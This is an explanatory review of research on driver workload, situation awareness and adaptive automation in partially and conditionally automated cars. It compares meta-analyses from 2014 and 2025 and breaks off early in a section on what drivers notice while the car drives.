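# Adaptive automation and driver situation awareness: what meta-analyses of workload in automated driving show

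## What do workload, situation awareness and adaptive automation mean for a driver?

Many cars on sale today can steer and control their speed on a motorway while the driver remains responsible. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have spent decades studying how this affects how demanding the drive feels, how much of the road the driver still notices, and how well the driver copes when the automation reaches a limit. Adaptive automation, one proposed remedy for problems in these areas, changes its prompts or its share of the driving in response to the driver, the task or the surroundings. The evidence comes from experiments in simulators and on real roads, and from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments into one estimate.

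A driver is on a motorway at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, in a car that is steering and keeping its distance from a van. The van changes lanes, revealing a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead, and the car does not slow down. Hard braking from that speed takes about 65 metres on a dry road, which leaves 85 metres, or a little under three seconds, for the driver to see the vehicle, realise that the car won't stop, and press the pedal. According to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, people start to respond a fraction of a second after they could first perceive a problem at best, but can take tens of seconds when the situation calls for thought rather than reflex. A driver who was watching the van may well stop in time, but one who was reading a message probably won't.

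Workload is the mental and physical effort that driving takes. Situation awareness is what the driver knows about nearby vehicles, the lanes on either side and the car's own systems. A driver is out of the loop when they are neither controlling the car nor keeping track of all this well enough to step in.

### What the SAE levels ask of the driver

The usual vocabulary for automated driving comes from *J3016* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International. It sorts driving automation into six levels based on what the driver and the system each do while the system is switched on.

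| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person in the driver's seat does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Nothing continuous, though it may warn or brake in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches for hazards, supervises, steps in at once when necessary |
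| 3 | Conditional automation | Does all the driving within set limits | Need not supervise, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | High automation | Does all the driving within set limits and reaches a safe stop without help | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Full automation | Does all the driving wherever a typically skilled person could | Rides as a passenger |

The motorway example is Level 2. The system handles the steering and the pedals, but it can recognise and respond to only some of the objects and events on the road, so the driver has to cover the others. SAE International uses the word "supervise" for this duty, which includes watching the system, correcting it when it acts wrongly and doing whatever part of the driving it leaves undone. The driver must do this even if the system gives no warning. The standard allows for the short glances away from the road that any driver makes to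 tune a radio or adjust the heating. A plain-language chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) tells owners that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

At Level 3 the system would be responsible for responding to the stopped vehicle. If it could not, or if it was about to leave the conditions it was designed for, it would have to issue a takeover request and keep driving for "at least several seconds" while the person resumed control, though the standard gives no exact number. While the system drives, the person only has to be receptive. SAE International distinguishes this from monitoring by comparing it to noticing a ringing telephone without having watched it. The person must also be receptive to some failures that trigger no request. They should feel and respond to a burst front tyre that pulls the car hard to the left, but they are not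 expected to notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror.

So the step from Level 2 to Level 3 replaces a continuous duty with an occasional one. There is no official level in between. A contributor to the standard, interviewed in the same July 2021 issue of Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, said that "Level 2-Plus", a label in common use, does not exist. Users do not always see the line clearly. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) examined how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels, and found that their understanding does not match the clarity the scheme offers. A revision of the standard began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards institute.

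When a study refers to a level of automation, the level describes the job the manufacturer has designed for the driver, whether or not the driver is doing it. Under the standard, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the "fallback-ready user", despite not being ready to take over. Researchers have also often grouped systems in ways that don't match the levels. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) describes highly automated driving (HAD) in its introduction as driving that no longer requires permanent attention to the road, but its study selection counted any system that controlled steering and speed together as HAD. Its HAD results therefore mix drivers who had to watch the road with drivers who did not, and can't be read as results for Level 2 or Level 3 alone.

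### Awareness, and what "the loop" is

Mica Endsley gave the standard account of situation awareness in her 1995 paper *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. She treated it as a basis for human decisions in many fields, limited mainly by attention and working memory. Her definition has three levels, each of which depends on the one before. For the motorway driver, perception means seeing a shape in the lane. Comprehension means understanding that the shape is a stationary vehicle and that the car is not braking for it. Projection means foreseeing that the car will hit it within five seconds, and perhaps also that a lorry in the next lane will have closed the gap by then. A driver can see the vehicle and still fail at comprehension by assuming that the car is responding to it.

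Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, traced the phrase "out of the loop" to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, and to experiments of the 1970s and 1980s in which pilots who had left the manual control loop were slower to detect changes in how the aircraft handled. By the time researchers applied the phrase to cars, some meant that the driver had let go of the controls, and others that the driver had stopped paying attention. Even within this working group of academics, regulators and car-company researchers from Europe, North America and Japan, members disagreed about what the loop was.

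Their solution was to separate physical control from monitoring:

- A driver *in the loop* is in physical control of the car and monitoring the driving situation.
- A driver *on the loop* is not in physical control but is monitoring.
- A driver *out of the loop* is not monitoring, whether or not they are in physical control.

The last definition includes someone who is steering by hand while lost in thought, so a driver can be out of the loop without automation. Research on automated driving usually uses the phrase more narrowly, for someone who is neither controlling the car nor keeping track of the driving situation. Level 2 requires the driver to be on the loop. Level 3 deliberately takes the driver out of the loop, although Merat and colleagues conceded that in practice the driver might have to stay on the loop to be ready for a request to take over.

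Merat and colleagues tied monitoring to Endsley's idea of situation awareness. The driver must attend to the road and also understand how the situation will develop, and the situation includes what the automation is doing. They also stressed that both monitoring and being in the loop are matters of degree. A system that steers but lets the driver feel the steering forces through the wheel keeps the driver partly in the loop. An experienced driver on a familiar road may monitor adequately with hardly any conscious effort, whereas an unfamiliar junction takes concentration.

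A committee reached this definition by discussion, and it leaves the empirical question open. In 2018 the same authors still said there was no concrete evidence for the common assumption that removing drivers from physical control impairs their response to danger.

### Measuring workload

Nobody can observe workload directly. De Winter and colleagues defined it as the outcome of questionnaires or tests of the cost or difficulty a driver experiences.

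The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (TLX). After a drive, the participant rates six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they performed. The researcher averages the ratings, with or without weights, into a score from 0 to 100. The Rating Scale Mental Effort (RSME) is simpler, with the participant marking one point on a 150-millimetre line labelled from no effort to extreme effort. De Winter and colleagues combined the two measures by dividing RSME marks by 1.5, which puts them on the same 0 to 100 range as the TLX.

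These ratings show how hard a drive felt in retrospect, but they capture brief changes in workload poorly. A single score after forty minutes combines a long quiet stretch with the four seconds in which a stopped vehicle appeared. Manual driving during an automated drive can also blur the difference between conditions, so de Winter and colleagues excluded from their pooled ratings any study in which drivers had used the automation for less than 75% of the driving time. Participants also always know whether the car was driving, and someone who expects automation to be restful may rate it as restful.

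The detection response task measures workload during the drive. Every three to five seconds, a small light comes on in the driver's view or a device on the skin vibrates, and the driver presses a button on a finger. Slow responses and missed signals suggest that the driver is mentally occupied with something else. The method detects changes in workload that a questionnaire would average out, but it adds a small task of its own, and a drowsy driver with almost nothing to do may respond as slowly as an overloaded one. A driver may also miss the light by looking elsewhere, which is a reason to prefer the vibration.

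Some experimenters measure workload by giving drivers a self-paced task on a screen in the car. The more items a driver completes, the more capacity driving must leave free, and so the lower the workload. Others record bodily signals such as heart rate.

### Measuring awareness

Tests of situation awareness are meant to measure what the driver knows. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulator without warning, blanks the screens and asks, for example, whether there was a car in the left-hand lane, whether the van ahead was getting closer and which vehicle would have become a hazard next. The experimenter scores the answers against the simulated traffic at the moment of the freeze. Because the questions can cover perception, comprehension and projection separately, SAGAT is the measure closest to Endsley's definition.

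The freeze method has its own weaknesses. Drivers answer from memory, so a low score may mean they forgot what they had noticed. Drivers also get no credit for reacting well to something they didn't consciously register. After one freeze, participants know what sort of question to expect and may start studying the traffic to prepare for the next. The method is also limited to simulators and video because real traffic can't be frozen.

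Gaze measures also work on the road. Researchers use cameras to measure the share of time a driver looks at the road ahead, the length of glances away, or how widely the eyes roam. Looking at a phone is good evidence that a driver is missing something outside, but looking at the road is weaker evidence of awareness, because people can look at something without taking it in. The spread of gaze is even harder to interpret. De Winter and colleagues noted that researchers treat a narrow spread as a sign of high workload, so a wide one would suggest spare capacity. But the eyes also roam widely when a driver checks the mirrors conscientiously or gazes at the scenery.

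Drivers with similar gaze patterns can differ in how ready they are to resume control. *The Human Factors of Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Louw, 2017) describes a series of simulator experiments in Leeds that pushed drivers progressively further out of the loop by hiding the view behind simulated fog and giving some of them another task. Their gaze generally became more scattered the further out of the loop they were. These differences in gaze between the groups disappeared within three seconds of the view returning, but in critical events the drivers who had been further out of the loop still took longer to resume control.

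The remaining measure is the driver's response in an emergency, including how soon and how sharply they brake or steer and whether the car hits anything. Safety depends on these outcomes, but they are indirect evidence of awareness. A driver may brake late because they had not seen the vehicle, because they saw it and trusted the car to stop, or because their foot was tucked under the seat. The reasoning can also become circular, because if slow braking is the only sign that a driver was out of the loop, being out of the loop cannot also explain the slow braking. Merat and colleagues suggested that one may assume drivers are out of the loop if they respond worse than they do in manual driving, but they also asked for a distinction between what puts a driver in that state and its consequences.

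### Why an easy drive need not be an unaware one

Low workload and poor situation awareness are different conditions, as De Winter and colleagues explain. In their model of the driver's task, automating the steering and pedals frees capacity, which the driver may use to scan the surroundings or to do something unrelated to driving, such as reading. Two people in identical cars could therefore both rate their workload at 20 out of 100, even if one could describe every vehicle nearby and the other none.

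A driver can also have high situation awareness and a high workload. Someone who conscientiously supervises a Level 2 car may be fully aware of the traffic but find it exhausting to keep watching for rare faults. Automation can therefore raise workload, although pooled workload ratings mostly fall when the car takes over both steering and speed.

Confusing workload with situation awareness can lead to misreading an experiment. A driver who completes many items on the in-car screen scores as having low workload, which is a good result, but they are not looking at the road while they use the screen, which is bad for situation awareness.

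### Fixed, adaptable and adaptive automation

Fixed, adaptable and adaptive automation differ in who or what determines how much of the driving the car does, and when. With fixed automation, the designer decides in advance, so whenever the system is on, it does the same part of the driving and gives every driver the same prompts. With adaptable automation, the driver decides, for example by switching off the automatic steering before roadworks and leaving the speed control on. With adaptive automation, the system itself changes how much of the driving it does.

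In the motorway example, a fixed system might remind the driver once a minute to hold the wheel. An adaptive one might track the driver's eyes with a camera and give the reminder only after the driver had looked away for several seconds, or sooner in dense traffic. A more ambitious version would return the steering to the driver for a few minutes, well before the van moved over, so that the driver was engaged in driving again when it did. The trigger could be gaze, heart rate, driving performance or traffic.

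Adaptable automation leaves the driver in charge, but it relies on drivers to notice their own inattention, which is hard to do while inattentive. Adaptive automation removes that need, but it makes changes that the driver did not ask for and may not notice. Merat and colleagues listed unnoticed mode switches among the possible harms of automation in general, and a system that switches by itself creates more opportunities for them.

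The terms "adaptable" and "adaptive" apply to functions rather than to whole cars. Almost every system on the market is adaptable in the weak sense that the driver turns it on and off, and the same car may also have an adaptive warning. Takeover requests are a borderline case. The car hands back its share of the driving, but only because the system cannot continue, whereas research on adaptive automation mostly studies changes made while the system could have continued.

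Despite its name, adaptive cruise control (ACC) is not adaptive automation. It adapts the car's speed to the vehicle in front, but its share of the driving stays the same regardless of traffic or how alert the driver is. The driver steers throughout, and that alone limits how far attention can wander. De Winter and colleagues cited earlier work showing that a person steering by hand has to check the road and correct the wheel at least every three seconds.

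### How a meta-analysis pools results

Experiments on drivers are usually small and rarely use the same scale, so a meta-analyst first has to convert their results to common units. The standardised mean change does this by dividing the difference between two conditions by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Suppose drivers rate their workload at 50 on average when driving manually and at 45 when the car drives, with a standard deviation of 10. The reduction is (50 − 45) / 10 = 0.5 standard deviations. A reduction of 7.5 points on a longer scale with a standard deviation of 15 would also be 0.5, so the analyst could average the two.

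Two meta-analyses can report different effects from identical data if they use different standard deviations. The 10 in the example is the standard deviation of ratings between people. Some analysts instead use the standard deviation of people's changes from one condition to the other, which is smaller when people who give high ratings in one condition also give them in the other. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two ratings, it would be about 6.3, and the same five-point reduction would give an effect size of 0.79 instead of 0.5.

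The analyst then averages the studies' results, normally giving more weight to the more precise studies. A fixed-effect model assumes that every study estimates the same true effect, so large studies dominate. A random-effects model allows the true effect to differ between studies, and weights the studies more equally as those differences grow. Heterogeneity means differences between studies beyond what chance would produce. When it is large, the average may not describe any particular car or road well. Publication bias occurs when studies with striking results are published more often than others, which makes a pooled effect look larger than it is.

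De Winter and colleagues used a simpler method than the standardised change. They converted workload ratings to percentages of the scale, set each study's manual score on the screen task to 100%, and averaged the results twice, once weighting studies by sample size and once equally. Percentages are easier to picture than standard deviations, but they do not account for how much drivers varied within a study. The researchers judged only two of the nine kinds of measurement they collected similar enough across studies to pool. These were the workload questionnaires and the self-paced screen task, both of which concern workload. They had to review the situation awareness studies one at a time, without a combined estimate.

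## Does automated driving reduce the driver's workload?

Drivers usually rate a car that steers and controls its own speed as easier to drive, but how much easier depends on what else they are doing and how researchers measure workload. The two main meta-analyses appear to contradict each other. De Winter and colleagues (2014) reported that workload ratings fell by almost half when a car took over both steering and speed. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) found no overall difference in workload between manual and Level 2 (partially automated) driving.

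### Two pooled estimates

De Winter and colleagues averaged questionnaire ratings of workload from 32 studies. On the scale from 0 to 100, mean workload was 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 with ACC and 22.7 with highly automated driving (HAD). Weighting the studies by sample size changed these means by at most one point. Average workload was lower with ACC than with manual driving in 22 of 24 comparisons, and lower with HAD than with manual driving in all 15.

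The three averages come from overlapping but different sets of studies, so the differences between them show the effect only roughly. In the 15 experiments that compared HAD directly with manual driving, the average rating fell from 47 to 23. In the 24 that compared ACC directly with manual driving, it fell from 45 to 38.

In the 12 studies that used the self-paced screen task, drivers completed on average 112% as many items with ACC as in manual driving, and 261% as many with HAD. One experiment, in which ten drivers completed more than five times as many items with HAD, raises the HAD average considerably. The median of the nine HAD results is 210%, or about twice as many items as in manual driving.

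Vasta and Biondi pooled 41 articles, published between 2012 and 2024, with 1,482 participants. Workload results came from 26 separate samples, half on real roads and half in simulators. Many samples had several measures, such as a rating and a heart rate, so the researchers used a random-effects model that groups the results from each study. They expressed each result as a standardised mean change, where a positive number means workload was higher in manual driving.

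| Workload results pooled by Vasta and Biondi | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All measures | 0.039 | −0.076 to 0.154 |
| Behavioural measures, mostly detection response times | −0.132 | −0.242 to −0.022 |
| Physiological measures | −0.028 | −0.171 to 0.115 |
| Ratings | 0.226 | −0.038 to 0.489 |
| Ratings, with a non-driving task in both modes | 0.578 | 0.308 to 0.847 |
| Ratings, with no non-driving task | 0.059 | −0.262 to 0.381 |

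By convention, a standardised change of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If workload ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, a change of 0.039 would be less than one point out of 100, and the upper end of its interval would be only about three points.

But the overall figure averages measures with opposite results. Ratings tend to show less workload under automation, as they did in 2014, while detection responses tend to show slightly more. The results differed significantly by type of measure (p < 0.001). Ratings also varied between studies far more than chance would produce, whereas the behavioural and physiological results did not. An average near zero therefore doesn't mean that drivers in each study found the two modes equally demanding.

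### Why the two answers differ

Much of the disagreement seems to come from whether the experimenters gave drivers a non-driving task. In Vasta and Biondi's data, drivers found automation clearly easier in the five studies with ratings that included such a task in both manual and automated driving. In the 12 studies without one, the estimated difference was close to zero. This split should be treated with caution because the researchers made it after noticing how much the ratings varied. An analyst who looks for an explanation after seeing the results has several chances to find one.

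The older data show the same pattern, however. Six of the 15 HAD comparisons come from two publications by Mark Young and Neville Stanton. Stanton also co-wrote the 2014 meta-analysis. Their simulator drivers had to compare figures on an in-car screen whenever they could spare the attention. In these six comparisons, the average rating fell 46 points, from 61 in manual driving to 15 under HAD. In the other nine, which had no self-paced screen task, it fell 10 points, from 38 to 28. Four of the six are groups of drivers from a single study of 114 people, so the six are not fully independent.

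This difference makes sense because a person who is steering while comparing figures on a screen has to keep looking back at the road. Automation lets the driver keep their attention on the figures. It therefore reduces the workload of doing another task while driving, which a Level 2 driver should not be doing anyway.

Automation made little difference in experiments with tasks that leave the eyes free. De Winter and colleagues described a simulator experiment in which 49 people played Twenty Questions, guessing an item by asking yes-or-no questions, and did about equally well in manual driving and HAD. Drivers with ACC also did no better than manual drivers at judging and recalling words over a hands-free telephone. There were few such experiments, and they may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Still, if automation freed a large amount of general mental capacity, drivers should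 have done somewhat better on these tasks. The 261% figure therefore probably reflects drivers' freedom to look away from the road more than any increase in spare mental capacity.

The level of automation explains less of the difference between the two meta-analyses than it might seem to. Vasta and Biondi describe the HAD studies in the 2014 meta-analysis as Level 4 or 5 in their introduction, but later say the same studies include partial automation. The later description is closer to the definition used by de Winter and colleagues, which covered any automation that controlled both steering and speed. Two publications appear in both meta-analyses, classed as HAD in one and Level 2 in the other. In the first, by Damböck and colleagues (2013), 24 drivers in a simulator rated their workload at 55 on average for manual driving and 33 for automated driving. The second, by Saxby and colleagues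 (2013), compared drives of different lengths.

Workload depends more on what the driver has to do while the car drives than on what the automation is called. In a simulator experiment by De Waard and colleagues (1999), drivers in an automated platoon travelled extremely close to the vehicle in front, which people normally find stressful, yet they rated their effort at only 11 out of 100, compared with 24 when driving manually. De Winter and colleagues suggested that effort was low because the drivers had nothing to do, not even an additional task.

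Drivers supervising real Level 2 cars have reported higher workload than when driving manually. In Banks and Stanton (2016), 32 people drove on the road for 40 minutes and rated mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration higher when the system was on. *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving* (2023) reported the same result with three production cars, although with only eight drivers. Ratings in that study were higher in cities than on highways and among less experienced drivers.

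Experience also mattered in an on-road study of 16 people by Stapel and colleagues (2019), in which only drivers already used to automation rated it as less demanding than manual driving. In the interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Tesla owners said that Autopilot, the company's motorway system, made driving less tiring. They said that FSD Beta, an unfinished system that also drives in towns, increased their workload because they had to be ready for it to do the wrong thing at any moment. These owners were technically minded early adopters, so their experience may not be typical, but the two systems come from the same manufacturer and both require supervision.

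A low workload rating is therefore hard to interpret by itself. The system may be so predictable that supervising it takes little effort, or the driver may have stopped supervising it. The second possibility is realistic, because Cretch, Spray and colleagues (2026), reviewing the evidence on Level 2 systems for the UK Department for Transport, found that drivers had a limited understanding of their responsibilities.

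The results are also harder to interpret because experimenters normally tell participants when to use the automation. Cooper and colleagues (2023) ran the only workload study in the 2025 pool that let drivers choose, and they inferred workload from signs of fatigue on video. Vasta and Biondi's table lists no difference in workload between manual and Level 2 driving when drivers followed instructions, but their discussion describes a reduction. The study doesn't establish whether requiring drivers to use automation adds to their workload.

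Different measures explain another part of the gap. De Winter and colleagues pooled only ratings and the screen task, both of which tend to favour automation. One of the six NASA-TLX ratings is for physical demand, which almost always falls when the driver no longer has to steer or use the pedals. Vasta and Biondi also included heart rate, brain activity, pupil size and detection responses, which mostly showed little change.

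The physiological average is also hard to interpret. In the experiment by Damböck and colleagues, drivers blinked more under automation but rated it as much easier. Vasta and Biondi treat more blinking as a sign of higher workload, so the same drivers count as evidence both that automation raises workload and that it lowers it. More blinking could equally mean that the drivers were getting sleepy. In a simulator study by Carsten and colleagues (2012), heart rate fell from 82.3 beats a minute in manual driving to 75.6 under HAD, but everyone drove manually first and with HAD last, and heart rate falls as people get used to an experiment.

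The choice between simulator and road may also contribute, but the evidence is weaker. Fourteen of the 15 HAD comparisons in the 2014 meta-analysis used simulators. The exception was a military truck convoy, where ratings fell from 51 to 40. Vasta and Biondi had a much better mix of settings and found no significant difference between them (p = 0.277). However, *A meta-analysis of the n-back task while driving* (Wittmann, von Janczewski and colleagues, 2021) pooled 20 studies in which drivers had to remember items from earlier in a sequence, and found that this additional task raised workload more in simulators than on the road. If that holds for screen tasks too, simulator studies with a screen task would make automation look especially helpful.

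Some of the best evidence that automation makes no difference to workload comes from real roads. In *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, Lohani and colleagues (2021) measured heart rate, heart rate variability and detection responses in 71 people who were new to partial automation. They reported "extreme evidence in favor of the null hypothesis", which is a stronger result than failing to find a difference. But the 2025 pool also contains separate articles by McDonnell and colleagues on brain activity and by Biondi and colleagues on detection responses, each with 71 drivers and the same split of 25 women and 46 men. These are very probably the same people, so the road evidence rests on fewer drivers than the number of articles suggests.

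Shahini and Zahabi (2022) pooled studies of workload under partial and high automation and of the return to manual control. *Assessing the physiological effect of non-driving-related task performance and task modality* (Coyne, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) combined 32 studies of Level 3 driving, in which the driver is allowed to do other things. Non-driving tasks raised heart rate and skin conductance and lowered heart rate variability, all signs of greater arousal. Results for visual and manual tasks were mixed. A person in an automated car may therefore have a higher heart rate because they are writing an email, and a physiological comparison with manual driving would then reflect the effects of both the task and the automation.

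### What unpublished results could change

Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias in the workload studies. Larger effects tended to come from less precise studies (Kendall's tau = 0.341, on a scale from −1 to 1). This pattern can arise when small studies are published only if their results are striking. Vasta and Biondi also had to leave out non-significant results from three articles because the articles gave too little information to calculate an effect.

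According to the meta-analysis, missing null results make a true difference between manual and Level 2 driving even less likely. This is reasonable for the overall average effect of 0.039, which would stay near zero if more null results were added. Missing results are a bigger concern for the ratings, because the estimate of 0.578 rests on only five studies. If similar studies with weaker results went unpublished, the true effect is smaller.

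The correlation between imprecision and effect size could also come from pooling different designs and measures, even if no results were withheld. Experiments that put different people in the manual and automated conditions are less precise than those that test the same people in both. Ratings also gave larger effects than the other measures.

Vasta and Biondi accepted only peer-reviewed articles, which makes them more likely to have missed unremarkable results. De Winter and colleagues included theses and technical reports, but had to exclude studies that reported only some of their data. Neither approach eliminates publication bias. However, publication bias is a poor explanation for the contrast between 46 and 10 points in the 2014 data, because it would have to distort the screen-task studies much more than the others.

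The estimate for workload ratings without a non-driving task is also imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from −0.262 to 0.381, which is compatible with a modest increase in workload, no change, or a moderate reduction. Vasta and Biondi conclude that drivers perceive similar workload in the two modes when there is no other task. The data are consistent with that conclusion but don't yet rule out a difference that a driver would notice.

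### Why a slow detection response is ambiguous

The only statistically significant behavioural result in the 2025 meta-analysis was an estimate of −0.132, meaning slightly worse performance with automation. Nine of the ten measures behind it were button-press times from the detection response task. If reaction times had a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, this would be a delay of about 13 milliseconds, far too short to matter in an emergency. Researchers disagree about what the result means.

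The conventional interpretation, also found in the international standard for the detection task, is that the driver is overloaded. Driving and the detection task draw on the same limited attention, so a demanding drive leaves less for the task. On this view, Level 2 driving is slightly more demanding than manual driving, presumably because monitoring the automation for mistakes takes effort.

Slow responses could also come from underload. A driver with little to do may lose focus, stop expecting anything to happen, or become sleepy, and then respond late despite having, in principle, plenty of attention available. If both overload and underload slow people down, responses should be fastest at moderate workload, and a slow response could mean that workload is either too high or too low. Biondi (2024) described this problem in a paper on detection tasks, and Vasta and Biondi relied on that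 paper when they declined to treat −0.132 as proof of greater workload.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, a simulator study of 48 drivers, those who trusted the automation most had lower workload, paid less attention to the road ahead and did worse on a detection task. This pattern is consistent with underload, as are the results of an experiment by Cha (2003), reported by de Winter and colleagues. Drivers in that experiment took 1.73 seconds to react to a red lamp during highly automated driving (HAD), compared with 1.06 seconds during manual driving, and many complained of drowsiness after sessions of about ten minutes.

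McDonnell and colleagues (2023), by contrast, attributed slower responses on American interstates to the demands of supervising the automation. Cooper (2024) reports that six weeks of daily practice reduced this slowing only on the simpler of two roads. Inattentive drivers would be expected to get slower with familiarity, so improvement with practice favours the overload interpretation. But the brain recordings supported neither explanation. Manual and automated driving did not differ in frontal theta, a brain rhythm that normally strengthens with mental effort, or in parietal alpha, which tends to strengthen when people disengage.

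Stapel and colleagues' results are the hardest to reconcile. Their drivers responded more slowly with the automation on, yet experienced users said it was easier, and heart rate did not change. The drivers may have put effort into supervision without realising it, or they may have relaxed too much.

Automation doesn't slow responses in every experiment, either. In two simulator experiments by de Winter and colleagues, drivers under HAD reacted faster to arrows on the screen, in one case taking 1.35 seconds instead of 1.97, and missed fewer of them. These drivers had an active task, whereas Cha's became drowsy. Vasta and Biondi advise interpreting detection times only alongside ratings or physiological measures. On its own, a slower response shows only that the driver was less ready to respond. It suggests overload if the driver also reports high demand, but underload if the driver's eyelids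 are drooping.

### What happens over a long drive

The main problem with supervising a car is that the driver has to keep doing it, and short experiments may miss this. As people keep watching for rare signals, they detect fewer of them or detect them more slowly, which psychologists call the "vigilance decrement". The drives in the 2014 meta-analysis averaged about an hour including practice, and none exceeded three hours.

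Saxby and colleagues assigned 72 people to manual or automated driving in a simulator for 10, 30 or 50 minutes, with about a dozen people in each combination. Workload ratings were similar in the two modes after 10 and 30 minutes. After 50 minutes, manual drivers rated their workload higher, because ratings had risen for manual driving but stayed roughly constant for automated driving.

In other experiments, drivers felt less burdened but still became less alert. Biondi and colleagues (2023), in *Vigilance decrement during on-road partially automated driving across four systems*, tested drivers on real roads for 160 minutes in total. Detection times were similar overall in manual and Level 2 driving, but they lengthened faster with the automation on. In an hour-long simulator experiment, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that detection times diverged in the same way, but only after 40 minutes,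 and that alpha activity increased. Both results are easy to miss in a meta-analysis of overall differences, which averages over the whole drive.

*Driver vigilance decrement is more severe during automated driving than manual driving* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2022) reports a study of 26 participants, with an average age of 19, who drove in a simulator for 40 minutes. Overall workload ratings did not differ between the automated and manual groups, although manual drivers reported more physical demand. So vigilance can decline faster without the driver finding the task easier or harder, and a workload questionnaire at the end of the drive would not detect the decline.

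There are two possible explanations for the decline. Sustained watching may be exhausting, which would explain why people in laboratory vigilance tasks often report high workload, stress and frustration. Or it may be so dull that people lose the motivation to continue. *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* makes a similar distinction between active fatigue, which results from high mental load, and passive fatigue, which results from monotony and low load. The cause determines whether a driver supervising the automation needs rest or something to do.

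Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mental workload accumulation effect of mobile phone distraction in L2 autopilot mode*, had people hold simple or complex phone conversations during manual or Level 2 driving. They measured workload over six stages of the drive using detection responses, pupil size and brain activity. With both kinds of conversation, workload in the two modes converged as the drive went on, so any early advantage of automation had gone by the end.

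The trend over time varies between studies. McDonnell and colleagues found that detection responses became faster over time under Level 2 automation but did not change in manual driving. Their drivers were gaining experience with the system, which may have offset any loss of vigilance. Vasta and Biondi concluded that findings on the effect of time were too mixed to support a general rule.

At the extreme, drivers fall asleep. When Omae and colleagues (2005) took 30 people for a drive in an automated car on a test track, eight fell asleep, even though the experimenters had told them that the steering might fail and need correcting. The review *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving* warns that automation may make drowsiness worse while the driver still has to be able to take control. Lohani and colleagues, however, found that people new to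 partial (Level 2) automation were as alert as manual drivers during drives of around 80 minutes on real roads. Those drivers had a new system to watch in real traffic and an experimenter in the car, so they had more reasons to stay awake than someone alone on a familiar commute.

### Does attention shrink when there is little to do?

Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers regulate their own workload, turning off the radio or ending a conversation when driving becomes too demanding and looking for something to do when it becomes too easy. This could explain how automation might remove part of the task and leave total workload unchanged, and it fits their finding that Level 2 drivers look away from the road more often. But the pooled workload figures are a weak test of the idea. A researcher was in the car in nearly all the experiments, and some experiments restricted phone use, so drivers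 had limited opportunity to take up other activities.

Young and Stanton proposed in *Malleable Attentional Resources Theory* (2002) that a person's attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little for some time, and does not recover instantly when the demand returns. Older theories treat this capacity as fixed, so any demand the car removes becomes spare capacity.

Suppose a driver has 100 units of attention and manual driving uses 70, leaving 30 free. When the car takes over, supervising it uses only 15. If the driver still has 100 units, 85 are now free. If the total has shrunk to 75, 60 are free, which is still twice as many as before, so the driver completes more items on the screen and reports an easier drive. Then the car fails to brake for an obstacle, and responding takes 90 units. A driver with 100 units could cope, but one with 75 could not, even though that driver was under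 no strain just before.

The example shows why the large gains in the screen task don't refute the theory. To test the theory, Young and Stanton divided the number of items a driver got right by the time the driver spent looking at the screen. When the car took over more of the driving, drivers completed more items in total but got fewer right per second of looking, as one would expect if they had less attention to give. A simpler explanation is that manual drivers who can spare only a brief glance have to work quickly, while drivers who don't need to look up can take their time. The ratio would then fall without any loss of attentional capacity.

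Brain recordings can measure attention without relying on how fast the driver chooses to respond. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, Solís-Marcos and colleagues (2017) played 20 simulator drivers a series of identical sounds with occasional odd ones, and recorded the brain's response to the odd sounds. A larger response normally means that more attention is available. The response was larger in manual driving, even though the drivers rated the automated drives as less mentally demanding. If drivers had a fixed supply of attention, the automated drives should have left more of it for the sounds. Sleepiness is unlikely to explain the result, because the drives lasted only about five minutes and ratings of sleepiness were the same in both modes.

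This is better evidence for the theory than the screen task, but the drivers may have had as much attention as before and directed it to their own thoughts. Figalová and colleagues (2024) found the same difference in brain responses with 30 people on real roads, over drives of two hours or more. Their participants rated the workload of the two modes as equal, so supervising the car may have taken up the missing attention, with no reduction in the total supply.

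## What do drivers notice when the car is driving?

When a car takes over some of the driving, what drivers notice depends largely on how they use the attention this frees. De Winter and colleagues came to this view in 2014 from a narrative review of experiments with opposite results, not from a pooled estimate. Drivers who were trying to spot things around them generally did better with automation than without it, while drivers who were busy with something else did worse.

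### Experiments with opposite results

Ma and Kaber (2005) tested the situation awareness of simulator drivers with the freeze method (SAGAT). Nine people driving with ACC averaged 83%, and nine driving manually averaged 68%. In a follow-up by Ma (2006), with ten people in each group, the scores were 77% and 52%. The ACC drivers still had to steer, so they could not look away for long, and the questions gave them a reason to study the traffic.

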